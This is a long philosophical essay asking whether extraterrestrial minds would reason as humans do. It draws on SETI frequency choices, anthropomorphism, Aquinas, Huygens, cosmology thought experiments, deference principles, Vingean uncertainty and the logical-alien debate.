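# Would Alien Minds Reason as We Do? Human Assumptions in Predicting What Other Intelligences Would Conclude

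## What it means to share a way of reasoning

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the scientific attempt to find signs of technology beyond Earth. It has no confirmed example to work from, so the people who design the searches have to guess what unknown beings would do. In *Searching for Interstellar Communications*, the physicists Cocconi and Morrison (1959) proposed listening for signals near 1,420 megahertz, where hydrogen atoms in space emit radio waves, because this frequency "must be known to every observer in the universe". They expected alien senders to choose it for the same reason.

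Mental simulation is predicting another mind by imagining its situation and running one's own reasoning on it. Radio searches have dominated SETI since it began, as Vidal, Fields and colleagues note in *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), but researchers use mental simulation in other kinds of search too. Vidal and colleagues argue that researchers should look for alien probes on Earth as well as elsewhere in the solar system. They imagine themselves as the travellers and reason that it would be absurd to travel for millennia, reach a system with life in it, and explore only the lifeless parts.

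A mind that developed elsewhere may or may not draw the same conclusion as we do from the same evidence. High intelligence wouldn't obviously guarantee agreement, since clever people often disagree about the same evidence even though they belong to one species. The answer depends largely on what "reasoning as we do" includes.

### Observers and their inferences

An *observer* is any being that gathers evidence and draws conclusions from it, such as a crow working out which of two boxes holds food. An observer's *architecture* is its mind's parts, memory, speed and way of learning. An octopus, which has most of its nerve cells in its arms, has a very different architecture from ours. A *mode of inference* is a way of getting from evidence or premises to a conclusion.

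Philosophers usually sort inferences into three types, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the standard definitions. In *deduction*, the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. For example, every prime number above two is odd and 31 is a prime number above two, so 31 is odd. *Induction* relies purely on observed frequencies. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, then she probably speaks both. *Inference to the best explanation*, also called abduction, picks the hypothesis that would best explain what we observe. If we find breadcrumbs, jam and an empty milk carton on the kitchen table in the morning, we infer that a housemate had a midnight snack.

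A burglar might have eaten the snack. Someone using inference to the best explanation can only choose among explanations that somebody has thought of, so the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the choice may be "the best of a bad lot". An alien who thought of different explanations could follow the same rule and reach a different conclusion. It could also weigh simplicity against generality differently when judging which explanation is best.

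A *prior* is the probability a reasoner gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. A doctor who thinks that one patient in a thousand has a certain disease starts from a prior of 0.001. Suppose three birdwatchers on an island see the same hundred ravens, all black, and revise their beliefs by the same rule. They drop every possibility the evidence rules out and scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion until they add up to one.

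- Ana began with even odds between "all ravens are black" and "each raven is black or white at the toss of a coin". Her confidence that the next raven will be black climbs from 75 per cent to near certainty.
- Ben was sure of the coin toss from the start, and he stays at 50 per cent.
- Carl was sure that the island has exactly 100 black ravens and 100 white ones, and he knows that he never saw the same bird twice. He drops from 50 per cent to zero.

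None of them has broken the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an entry on the theory that treats degrees of belief as probabilities, uses a similar flock of ravens to show that the rules for revising beliefs don't by themselves determine whether a hundred black ravens should raise or lower one's confidence that the next will be black. Bayesians disagree about whether some further rule does. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that is internally coherent. Objective Bayesians also require priors to be free from bias, which roughly means spreading belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. If subjective Bayesians are right, an alien with Carl's prior is strange but not irrational.

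### Standards, assumptions and procedures

A mind could share our standards for which conclusions follow from which premises and how much support a conclusion needs. It could share our starting assumptions about the world, including the concepts in which we frame them. Or it could share our working procedures, the steps we actually carry out when we reason. People confuse these because they often occur together in everyday life, but a mind could share one without the others.

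A police officer might estimate the size of a crowd from a photograph. If the square measures 5,000 square metres and she assumes two people per square metre, she multiplies and gets 10,000. She would drop that figure if a better count contradicted it.

A journalist shares only her standards. He watches one of the square's four exits, counts 4,500 people leaving, assumes that the exits are equally busy and arrives at 18,000. His assumptions and method differ from hers, but each can check the other's arithmetic, and they agree that the two figures can't both be right. The rally's organiser shares only her assumptions. He accepts the 5,000 square metres and the two people on each, but instead of multiplying, he compares the photograph with his memory of last year's, and he holds that a figure is correct once his committee has voted for it. A city councillor shares only her procedure. He multiplies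 area by density as she does, but he assumes four people per square metre, and he sees no reason to give up his 20,000 when a full count at the exits comes to 12,000.

The organiser and the councillor have bad but familiar standards. Philosophers dispute whether there could be a much stranger thinker, the logical alien, whose reasoning follows basic laws of logic different from ours.

Two procedures can lead to the same number, but knowing which one someone uses helps an outsider predict their conclusion when time runs short or somebody makes a mistake. An outsider who knows how the officer and the journalist work can expect the officer to make errors when people bunch up near the stage and the journalist to make them when people leave by a side street.

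Assumptions and concepts cause more trouble for SETI than logic does. An alien with impeccable logic will not tune a transmitter to 1,420 megahertz unless it also has radio astronomy and some interest in being heard. *The Last Arecibo Message* (2024), a design for an interstellar radio message, allows that another civilisation might understand mathematics and language differently. It also requires the recipients to have a deep understanding of electromagnetism, optics, engineering and mathematics, because otherwise they could not detect the message or make sense of it. These two positions are consistent only if the difference in mathematics is fairly shallow, such as a difference in notation or in which branches a civilisation developed first.

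### Seeing too much of ourselves, and too little

*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human traits to something non-human. *Anthropocentrism* means using humans as the standard for judging other minds. A person can do either without the other. Calling a thunderstorm angry is anthropomorphic, but it doesn't involve judging the storm by a human standard. Someone who denies that a crow can plan because it can't put the plan into words is being anthropocentric, without attributing any human trait to the crow.

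Animal researchers define anthropomorphism more narrowly. In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, the philosopher Kristin Andrews defines it as attributing *uniquely* human mental characteristics to other animals. A charge of anthropomorphism is therefore harder to prove than it sounds, because the accuser must first know which characteristics only humans have. Most researchers accept that animals have fear and desire, for instance, so these do not count as uniquely human.

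People have long been criticised for projecting human traits onto other beings. The ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes mocked Homer's humanlike gods by suggesting that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods that looked like horses. In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (1997) coined the word "anthropodenial" for the opposite mistake, blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals. He describes Georgia, a chimpanzee at a research centre, who fills her mouth with water when she sees visitors coming, mingles with the other chimpanzees with her lips closed, for minutes if necessary, and then sprays the visitors. A strict behaviourist would say that Georgia plans nothing and that the visitors' shrieks have rewarded the habit.

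That description looks more economical, and psychologists have a rule, Morgan's canon, that favours the simpler mental process. De Waal argues that when two closely related species act in the same way, the same mental processes probably lie underneath, and that a huge gap between them is the less economical assumption. He once looked Georgia in the eye, pointed at her and told her in Dutch that he had seen her. She stepped back, let some of the water dribble out and swallowed the rest. Anyone who had ruled out intentions in advance would have had little reason to expect that, though a behaviourist could still attribute it to learned cues. Denying a similarity is a claim about the world, and when it is false it leads to bad predictions, just as a false resemblance does. One of De Waal's examples of a false resemblance is the grin of a rhesus monkey, which looks like delight but signals submission.

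Only part of this applies to extraterrestrials. Assuming that they differ from us is as much a bet as assuming that they are similar. But de Waal bets on similarity because of kinship, and an alien presumably shares no ancestor with us. An argument for similarity would need another basis, such as the physics and mathematics that we and they both have to deal with.

### Angels, planet-dwellers and Martians

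In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas asked whether angels, which he treated as minds without bodies, reason. In the part of his *Summa Theologiae* titled *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge*, he concluded that they don't, if reasoning means advancing from one known thing to another. On his account, a human who has grasped the axioms of geometry still has to work out the theorems one at a time, while an angel who grasps a principle sees at once everything that follows from it, much as a person sees an object and its reflection in a mirror together. He thought humans need steps because of "the feebleness of their intellectual light".

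Aquinas holds that angels understand syllogisms but don't learn anything by means of them. He is answering the objection that angels can construct syllogisms because humans can, and a higher power can do whatever a lower one can. An argument that is valid for us is therefore valid for an angel, though the angel doesn't reach conclusions by our procedure. In his account of demons, Aquinas also describes something like a difference in starting assumptions. Demons are never wrong about the natural properties of things, but they may judge by those properties alone and ignore God's interventions, so a demon who sees a dead man may conclude that he will not rise again.

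Scholars disagree about how much angels' thinking differs from ours in Aquinas's account. On the usual reading, angels do what we do with more skill, as a master silversmith makes the same vase as an apprentice in fewer and surer movements. Therese Scarpelli Cory (2018) rejects this reading in *Embodied vs. Non-Embodied Modes of Knowing in Aquinas*. For Aquinas, a human gets the general concept of an apple from apples, through the senses and the imagination, while an angel has no senses and has its concepts from the start. Cory argues that an angel therefore grasps a different kind of general concept, and that its knowing is a different kind of mental act from ours. If she is right, a mind's architecture shapes its concepts as well as its procedures, so we can't imagine a human thinker without a body and assume the concepts would stay the same. Aquinas describes in some detail a thinker who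 accepts all our valid arguments without reasoning through them step by step, but his account isn't evidence about any actual mind, because he worked from scripture, Aristotle and older theologians.

More than four centuries later, the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens took the opposite view of procedure in *The Celestial Worlds Discover'd* (1698). He argues that reason on other planets must be the same as ours. The inhabitants' morals and passions might be somewhat different, but in judging consequences, and above all in geometry, their reason must be "exactly the same, and go the same way to work with ours", and they can differ only in how much they know. He adds that what is true in one part of the universe is true in all of it. That is a fair argument for shared standards but not for shared procedures, because Aquinas's angels inhabit the same universe and understand things in an entirely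 different way.

From there Huygens argues that creatures with reason will study the stars, which requires instruments, and that making instruments requires saws, files and some hard metal. Observers must also write down what they see, so they need hands, or something as good, and a society to live in. He eventually gives the planets ships with anchors and pulleys, tables of sines, logarithms, and music that very likely uses fifths and thirds. He hesitated to include telescopes because he feared readers might laugh and reject his other conjectures too.

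Vanity is an unlikely explanation for all this, since Huygens was arguing against it. He thought it mere pride to suppose that only Earth had astronomers. He called it "a very ridiculous opinion" that a rational soul can live only in a human shape, and he considered planet-dwellers with skeletons on the outside, like lobsters, objecting mainly that their fingers would be clumsy. But to avoid ranking the other planets below Earth, he gave them everything that Earth has, so his rejection of anthropocentrism led him to anthropomorphism.

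Huygens knew that he was guessing. Marinucci (2022), in *Christiaan Huygens' Verisimilia de planetis and its Relevance for Interpreting the Cosmotheoros*, traces the *Cosmotheoros* to drafts of about 1690 and describes the considered method behind it. Huygens held that science deals with what exists, not with everything possible, and that where experience is lacking one has to judge by probability. He based his probabilities on likeness. Anyone who has watched the dissection of a dog expects to find a heart and lungs in a bullock, and the animals of America turned out to have feet, wings and hearts like Europe's, though in his view God could have made them quite different. The induction is weaker than Huygens could have known, because dogs, bullocks and American birds all descend from common ancestors and so are closer to one case than to many.

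In *Imagining the Alien*, Djorgovski (2025), an astronomer at the California Institute of Technology, surveys imagined beings from Greek mythology to *Star Wars* and finds that people long before and after Huygens nearly always modelled them on their own cultures. The Greek gods dressed like their worshippers and had the same technology. In 1835 a newspaper, *The Sun*, reported furry people with bat wings on the Moon, and an artist in Naples who drew one the next year put a volcano like Vesuvius in the background. The astronomer Percival Lowell mapped what he took to be irrigation canals on Mars, but they were an optical illusion. Early in the twentieth century Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all thought they had picked up radio signals from Mars, at frequencies that can't get through Earth's upper atmosphere. Marconi believed the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse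 code.

There are exceptions, mostly in written science fiction. Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* (1961) has a thinking ocean that covers a planet. In *Roadside Picnic* (1972), by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, visitors stop on Earth, ignore everyone and leave litter that humans struggle to understand. Arthur C. Clarke moved in this direction over twenty years. The aliens in *Childhood's End* (1953) bring gifts and want something in return. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), they intervene in human evolution and want nothing. In *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973), an alien ship crosses the solar system without responding to anyone.

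Djorgovski suspects that the pattern reflects a limit of the human mind, not just laziness. Household pets share our planet and evolutionary history but still can't follow human science, and we may be in the same position towards advanced aliens. His examples don't support a conclusion that broad. He selected them rather than counting how often the pattern occurs, and they mostly concern bodies, motives and machines. A novelist could copy all of those from life on Earth and still be right about how aliens reason. The survey does establish where human guesses tend to come from, which is a good reason to trust them less, but showing that a particular guess is false requires later observation, as happened with Lowell's canals.

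Djorgovski applies the same suspicion to SETI. To search for radio signals and laser pulses is to assume that aliens want to announce themselves, that they would do it with the technology of mid-twentieth-century Earth, and that we could understand the result. He considers this highly unlikely, though he supports the searches. He writes that a more rigorous approach is to assume that only mathematics, physics, chemistry and information theory may be truly universal. Huygens had been most certain of geometry, whose principles he held to be "immutably the same in all times and places".

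## How the assumption of equal or greater intelligence is used

Huygens assumed that the inhabitants of other planets were as rational as we are, and inferred that they would do geometry as we do. People still argue this way, often about conclusions much less certain than those of geometry. The general argument is that because an observer is at least as intelligent as we are, and we concluded C from evidence E, the observer would conclude C too.

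In 1925 the astronomer Cecilia Payne worked out from the spectra of stars that they consist mostly of hydrogen. A mind at least as good as hers would agree only if several other things were true:

- It has the evidence. A species living under permanent cloud has no stellar spectra.
- It asks the question. An observer might steer by the stars for thousands of years without wondering what they contain.
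- It has the concepts, which here include chemical elements and ionised gas.
- It weighs the evidence as we do. Henry Norris Russell, one of the leading astronomers of the day, saw Payne's result and told her that so much hydrogen was impossible. He was confident that the Sun had roughly the same composition as the Earth's crust.
- C is right. Russell came round within four years, but until then most astronomers shared his view, and a really superior observer would not have.

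Intelligence can help an observer gather evidence and invent concepts, but it doesn't guarantee either. People who use the argument usually make the observer superior to be surer that it would agree with C. But if C is wrong, the better the observer reasons, the more likely it is to notice the mistake.

### A frequency that everyone should know

Cocconi and Morrison filled in more of these gaps than most. They pictured a society much older and better equipped than ours, which had long expected science to develop near the Sun and had already set up a channel for the newcomers. They acknowledged that this motive was an assumption. They used physics to narrow the choice of channel. Planetary atmospheres may absorb radio waves below about 1 megahertz or above about 30,000, and signals in visible light or gamma rays would need either great power or very complicated techniques. The remaining radio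 band contains the hydrogen line at 1,420 megahertz. Cocconi and Morrison reasoned that the senders would transmit there because they would expect a young civilisation to build sensitive receivers for that frequency early on.

The superior minds in this story have to predict what we will do, and we have to predict their prediction. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling analysed games like this, where players must coordinate without communicating, and called the obvious choices focal points. Two people trying to meet in New York without an agreed place do better to try famous landmarks at noon than to wander about. Schelling gave the hydrogen line as another example. *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI* (Wright, 2020) describes a 2006 American television programme that staged the New York game. The players found each other within hours, at the Empire State Building and in Times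 Square. They succeeded because they all knew the city's landmarks, but we can be sure of having very little in common with an alien species.

Wright looks for a landmark that owes less to human culture. In 1900 the physicist Max Planck built units of time, length and energy out of constants of nature such as the speed of light, and wrote that they would keep their meaning "for extraterrestrial and non-human cultures". The frequency that corresponds to Planck's unit of time is far too high for anyone to use, so Wright scales it down by repeatedly multiplying by the fine-structure constant α, a pure number of about 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism:

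ν = αⁿ / (2π t_P)

Here t_P is the Planck time and n is a whole number. The formula gives orange light with a wavelength of 610 nanometres for n = 13, a radio frequency of 26.158 gigahertz for n = 15, and a radio frequency of 190.89 megahertz for n = 16.

But Wright had to make several choices to arrive at his list of frequencies. Physicists use two versions of Planck's constant that differ by a factor of 2π, and the other version gives a different list. Scaling by the base of natural logarithms instead of α, or starting from the mass of the electron, would change the list too. Because sender and receiver are moving, they must also agree on what to measure the frequency relative to, and there are at least four candidates. Wright remarks that an observational astronomer will find the frequencies that atoms actually emit most obvious, while a theoretical physicist will prefer the constants.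 These two groups differ even though both are human and took many of the same university courses. Wright concedes that there is no very strong argument for his list over the others.

There are many others. *Listening to the Standard Candles* (2026) mentions proposals to time signals by the passage of planets across their stars, or to use the lines along which a star's gravity focuses light. Vidal and colleagues describe how researchers widened the original target to a band from 1,420 to about 1,670 megahertz, where the hydroxyl radical emits, and then added lasers. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) still favours the hydrogen line as the most economical proposal, because the concept of hydrogen may be a "Cognitive Universal". Whether it is one depends on whether aliens would have our physics. Humans, at least, do seem to converge on the general strategy. According to *Exoplanets and SETI* (2017),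 two later groups of researchers worked out for themselves the idea of a mutual search, apparently without knowing Schelling's work.

Human practice complicates the expectation that aliens would transmit at the hydrogen line, 1,420 megahertz. *SETI@home* (2025), which reports on a project that searched a 2.5-megahertz band around the line, argues that aliens who know of it would probably use it to map the galaxy, so many observers should be tuned to it. Human astronomers use it this way, so regulations reserve the frequency for listening. *The Last Arecibo Message* considers the frequency ideal for its transmission but, because of this restriction, proposes a radar band near 2,380 megahertz instead. If alien astronomers reason as we do about this too, they will also listen at the hydrogen line and avoid transmitting there.

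Long (2019), in *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI*, also doubts the motive, because aliens might hide from other worlds for safety or have no interest in us.

A frequency can be worth checking even if the prediction that aliens would choose it is a bad one. The pilot observations for *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) included 1,420 megahertz because of its history as a focal point, but they covered the whole range from 1,064 to 2,378 megahertz. *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) treats an alien's preferred wavelength as essentially unknown. When a receiver can take in billions of channels at once, checking a few special ones more carefully takes almost no extra work, and Wright calculates that it improves sensitivity there several times over. Döbler and Carbon (2024) also point out, in *Inferring their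 minds and analysing our beliefs*, that a search can only find aliens whose behaviour fits the search method. Cocconi and Morrison needed only some aliens to think as they did, and the evidence since then does not support the larger claim that every observer in the universe would.

### Astronomers who reason well and get it wrong

Observers could share our physics, ask our questions, reason without error and still reach a false conclusion. *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology* (Krauss and Scherrer, 2007) describes astronomers of the far future in this position. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, and within about 100 billion years it will carry every galaxy outside our local group past a horizon from beyond which no new light can reach us. The light those galaxies emitted before crossing the horizon will fade over the following trillions of years. The Milky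 Way and Andromeda will have merged by then, and the astronomers will see one galaxy surrounded by darkness.

They will have lost all three kinds of evidence on which we base the Big Bang theory. No other galaxies will be visible, so they won't be able to observe galaxies receding. After 100 billion years, the microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe, will have stretched to a wavelength of about a metre, and its intensity will have dropped by a factor of about a trillion. Before the universe reaches fifty times its present age, the waves will be too long to travel through the thin gas between the stars, so no instrument inside the galaxy could detect them. The chemical evidence will also be lost. The Big Bang turned about a quarter of ordinary matter into helium, but stars make more, and after many generations of stars the share may reach 60 per cent.

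Even with general relativity, these astronomers would not discover that the universe is expanding. Under Einstein's equations, a universe evenly filled with matter tends to expand or contract, but theirs would look like a single galaxy in empty, static space, which breaks no law they know of. Krauss and Scherrer conclude that they would believe in a static "island universe", as astronomers did around 1900. They could estimate the age of their oldest stars, so they would know that the island had not always existed, but they would be unlikely to infer a Big Bang.

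The astronomers in this story, who have never seen the microwave background, would also have little reason to ask how much of their helium was older than the stars. Our own physicists fully developed the theory of how the Big Bang made helium only after the microwave background was discovered.

Loeb (2011), in *Cosmology with Hypervelocity Stars*, calls this kind of pessimism naive. About once every 100,000 years, the region around the black hole at our galaxy's centre flings out a star at more than 1,000 kilometres a second, fast enough to escape the galaxy. Such stars would be the only sources of light outside the merged galaxy. The galaxy's gravity slows them out to roughly 7.5 million light-years, and beyond that cosmic acceleration speeds them up. By tracking the changing Doppler shifts in their spectra, an astronomer could measure the acceleration and calculate the density of the dark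 energy that causes it. The best spectrographs now expected would need to be about thirty times more sensitive to do this with the most distant such stars that exist today, but astronomers in Loeb's scenario would have a trillion years to improve them.

Loeb then tries to recover the rest of cosmic history. Divide the galaxy's average density by about 200, he suggests, and the result is the density of the universe when the galaxy formed, which would show that matter was once much denser than it is now. This step is weaker. The factor of 200 comes from a model in which galaxies condense out of an evenly filled universe, and even filling is the very thing that Krauss and Scherrer's astronomers have no reason to believe in. Loeb has shown that they could discover dark energy. To get from there to the Big Bang, somebody would have to guess that the void was once full. (Loeb also mentions that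 they might still have our cosmology textbooks.)

Krauss and Scherrer disagree with Loeb about what future astronomers will be able to see, but none of them questions those astronomers' intelligence. Krauss and Scherrer add that observers living when the universe was a tenth of its present age could not have detected dark energy. We may also be missing something because of when we live, and aliens living now would be missing it too. They might then agree with us completely even though we were all wrong.

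### A greater mind that overlooks us

Sometimes the conclusion C is about us. We judge ourselves intelligent and assume that a more intelligent visitor would recognise this. Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*, accept that anyone who arrived from another star would be more intelligent than we are, since they would have built a craft that we can't. But they reject the common further assumption that the greater intelligence must contain ours as an earlier stage, and so must understand or at least recognise it. We don't think fish are intelligent in the way we are, and the visitors might think the same about us. If so, they would not recognise our numbers, formulas and art as the work of minds.

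They offer the evolutionary argument that human intelligence evolved to compensate for our lack of claws or armour. A species with different physical traits might solve in other ways the problems we solve by thinking, and use its intelligence for something else. They also draw on feminist philosophy, which holds that people's place in society shapes what they come to know. If so, an alien's society would be a second unknown, as well as its biology.

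They are right about the logic. Being better at something does not mean understanding those who are worse at it. A fluent reader can't easily recall how a six-year-old sounds out a word, even though she once did it herself.

The claim that visitors would fail to recognise us at all has much weaker support. Szocik and Abylkasymova suggest that the visitors might not take our artefacts for the work of any living thing. But we can easily see that a bird made a nest, even if we think little of the bird's intellect. Visitors who have built a spacecraft know about metals, fuel and orbits, so it is hard to see how they could mistake a communications satellite for a rock. Szocik and Abylkasymova also mention strong arguments that physical laws push every intelligence towards similar ways of solving problems. They present their scenario as a thought experiment, which shows that such a visitor is conceivable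 but does not justify the word "unable" in their title.

Döbler and Carbon object to the argument "we do X, so all of them will", and also to the milder "X is possible and reasonable, so some of them are bound to do it". Their example is the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who argued in 1975 that because humans colonise, at least one alien species would have colonised the galaxy, and that because none has, there are no aliens. Döbler and Carbon prefer to ask what a behaviour requires. For example, technology visible from light-years away requires a body that can manipulate its surroundings, and probably a good deal of cooperation. They consider this a legitimate use of the human case because it treats us as one possible arrangement among others. Their warning that a possible behaviour isn't necessarily a probable one also applies to the idea that alien visitors would overlook us.

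### Three frames of a falling apple

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humans are the superior minds. The average IQ is 140, and people as clever as Einstein are common. Stars begin to brighten and dim, sending one bit a second, and after six weeks they have sent about four million bits. People notice that the bits form a grid. Years later, two theories remain. The grid either depicts objects in a five-dimensional space or encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern that grows by simple rules. Ten years after the first grid, a second arrives. It fits small movements in the five-dimensional space but doesn't match anything the automata predict. By the time the senders teach the humans a word for "rock", the humans have inferred much of the senders' physics and are working on their psychology.

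Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" but one under direct consideration. One bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but this limit still allows an observer to learn a great deal from very little data. Yudkowsky has in mind an ideal called Solomonoff induction, in which a reasoner considers every hypothesis that a computer could run, gives simpler ones higher priors, and updates on each bit.

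titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, replies that the frames don't contain the right information. A video of two falling apples shows both accelerating downwards at the same rate and neither moving towards the other. On the face of it, that is evidence against a theory in which masses attract each other. Two apples half a metre apart do attract each other, with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century, he needed 160-kilogram balls, a delicate balance and a sealed enclosure to keep out draughts.

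Simpler theories also fit the video. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture some 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in it, so a reasoner who prefers simple hypotheses would be slow to accept it. That reasoner would have even less reason to accept general relativity, which differs from Newton's theory only in effects far too small for a webcam to detect, such as a slight bending of starlight near the Sun. titotal illustrates the post with separate pictures of an apple and some grass, and reveals near the end that both are computer graphics, made with code that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

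The two are partly addressing different claims. titotal takes the passage to mean that the machine would find these theories *likely*, and admits that there are other readings. If Yudkowsky means only that a mind listing all the simple theories would include general relativity, he may well be right. The spaceship even suggests a route to it, since Einstein himself started from the thought that gravity and acceleration feel the same. But a theory's presence on the list is little guide to what the observer would conclude, and titotal has the stronger argument on that question. The story supports him. Its brilliant humans spend ten years unable to decide between the five-dimensional space and the automaton, until a second grid settles the matter.

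### Deferring to a better-placed judge

Philosophers have a precise way to ask how confident we should be that a superior observer would agree with us. *Deference* means adopting as our own the probability that we know a better-placed judge to hold. A judge's credence in C is the probability that the judge gives to C. We defer to an observer about C if, for every value of p,

P(C | the observer's credence in C is p) = p

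So if we learned that the observer was 70 per cent sure of C, we would become 70 per cent sure ourselves. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls principles of this type Reflection.

With an alien that we have never met, we don't know p. We can still average over the values it might take, weighting each by how likely we think it is:

P(C) = Σ P(credence is p) × P(C | credence is p) = Σ P(credence is p) × p

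The sum on the right is the credence we expect the observer to have, so it must equal our own. Suppose we are 90 per cent sure of C. We might think there are five chances in six that the observer is 98 per cent sure and one in six that it is 50 per cent sure, which averages to 90. We can't defer to it and also expect it to be 98 per cent sure on average, because then we should already be 98 per cent sure ourselves.

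If the observer is fully informed, it knows whether C is true, so its credence is either one or zero. The average is then 0.9 only if the observer accepts C with probability 0.9. Making it more intelligent won't raise that figure, because the remaining 0.1 is our own doubt about C. For the same reason, we can't support a view by saying that any advanced alien would share it, since we can't be surer of the alien's agreement than we already are of the view. Actually meeting an alien who agreed would be different, because its agreement would be new evidence.

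Most observers are not fully informed. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that this one has the decisive evidence and, if it does, a 0.7 chance that it ever asks the question. Suppose too that neither fact tells us anything about whether C is true, and that without them it forms no view. The probability that it accepts C is then

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504

which is about even odds. The probability that it considers C and rejects it is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.06. In the remaining 44 per cent of cases it has no opinion. We began at 90 per cent and never doubted the observer's intelligence, and most of the drop comes from cases in which C simply doesn't come up. The figures are invented, but the multiplication is hard to escape, and a further 0.8 for having the right concepts would bring the result down to 0.4. Krauss and Scherrer's astronomers would do worse than this, since without the evidence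 they don't stay silent. They believe something false.

Reflection fails for experts that Dorst and colleagues call *modest*, meaning they are not certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Suppose an observer has the expert opinions but is only 70 per cent sure that it does. If we learned what the expert opinions were, we would know for certain that this observer had them, so we shouldn't copy its 70 per cent on that point. Dorst and colleagues instead propose deferring to an expert when we would rather have any decision made on its probabilities than on our own. They prove that this amounts to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than ours by every reasonable measure. Under this test we needn't match the expert's number exactly, so our credence is no longer guaranteed to equal the credence we expect it to have.

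People often defer to others only on particular subjects. They defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Similarly, an alien astronomer might deserve our deference about the insides of stars but not about whether a particular human is joking, even though assuming that aliens are "at least as intelligent as we are" can seem like a reason to defer to them about everything.

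### Predicting the win without the moves

The argument so far has concerned what the observer would conclude, and has depended very little on how it would reach those conclusions. A superior mind's steps may be hard to predict even when we can predict that it will succeed. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, its programmers could not have predicted its moves. If they could have, they could have played as well as it did. But they knew it would choose moves aimed at winning, and they had good reason to think it would win.

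*Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge planned a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence but never wrote it. He once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that the more powerful we believe a chess program to be, the more certain we are of the game's result and the less certain we are of the program's next move.

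A thought experiment in *Vingean uncertainty* separates the two kinds of prediction. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, we write down how likely each legal move seems. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. On any single turn our expectations about the two players are identical, but we expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that we missed something, while one from RandomBlue is probably just a bad move. Similarly, an alien's rejection of C should make us less confident in C if we have good reason to think the alien is a better judge of the question.

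Chess makes this kind of prediction easier than other subjects do, because both players can see the whole board, the rules settle what counts as winning, and we know that Deep Blue is trying to win. We can reasonably expect an alien to discover that stars contain hydrogen, perhaps by steps we could never follow, but only if it has stellar spectra and wants to know what stars contain. Sometimes we can learn a little about a mind's aims from what it leaves behind. If we came across a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently between its parts, without having any idea what the machine was for.

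*Vingean uncertainty* allows one exception, for domains so simple and closed that we already know the best way to play. In noughts and crosses, for example, even a much more intelligent opponent can't beat a person who knows the best moves.

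## Philosophical arguments that every thinker must share our logic

If we can predict any part of an alien's reasoning with near certainty, it should be elementary logic. An alien may never have wondered what stars contain, but we would be astonished if it said that they contain hydrogen and also that they don't. Many philosophers think we can rule this out in advance, because a being that rejected the basic laws of logic would not be reasoning at all. If they are right, an alien must share some of our standards to count as an observer.

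### Descartes and the limits of our minds

René Descartes thought that the laws of logic could have been different. *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* (Conant, 1991) collects the passages where he says so. He held that God was free to make contradictory statements true together, and could have made twice four not equal eight. Thomas Aquinas had argued that a contradiction isn't something anyone could bring about, so God's inability to do so doesn't limit his power. Descartes thought this confused what is possible with what humans can conceive. In his view, God gave us minds that can't conceive of a mountain without a valley, but we shouldn't conclude that God couldn't have made one.

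Descartes admitted that he could not understand a world with true contradictions. He claimed only to know that God could have made one. He compared knowing this without understanding it to touching a mountain that we can't put our arms around.

His view doesn't depend on God. If evolution produced our minds instead, our inability to believe a contradiction could still be just a fact about human brains, and a brain with a different history might be able to believe one.

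Leibniz objected that an act of will needs a reason. If God chose the laws of logic, he would have had no reason for his choice, and it would merely have happened. Kant later treated the rules of logic as rules for any understanding, not only the human one. On this view, neither God's logic nor an alien's could differ from ours.

### Frege's charge of madness

In the nineteenth century many logicians took the laws of logic to be psychological laws, meaning generalisations about how people think. Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, attacked this view in the preface to *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893). One of his examples was the law of identity, that every object is identical with itself. As a psychological law, it would have to be something like "people in 1893 find it impossible to regard an object as different from itself", which is a claim about certain people at a certain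 date. The law of identity is not about people or dates, and it could be true even if everybody thought it false.

Frege then imagined that we found beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours. A logician who treats the laws of logic as psychological laws could say only that their laws hold for them and ours for us. Frege wanted to ask who was right, and he had no doubt that we were and that we would have discovered "a hitherto unknown type of madness".

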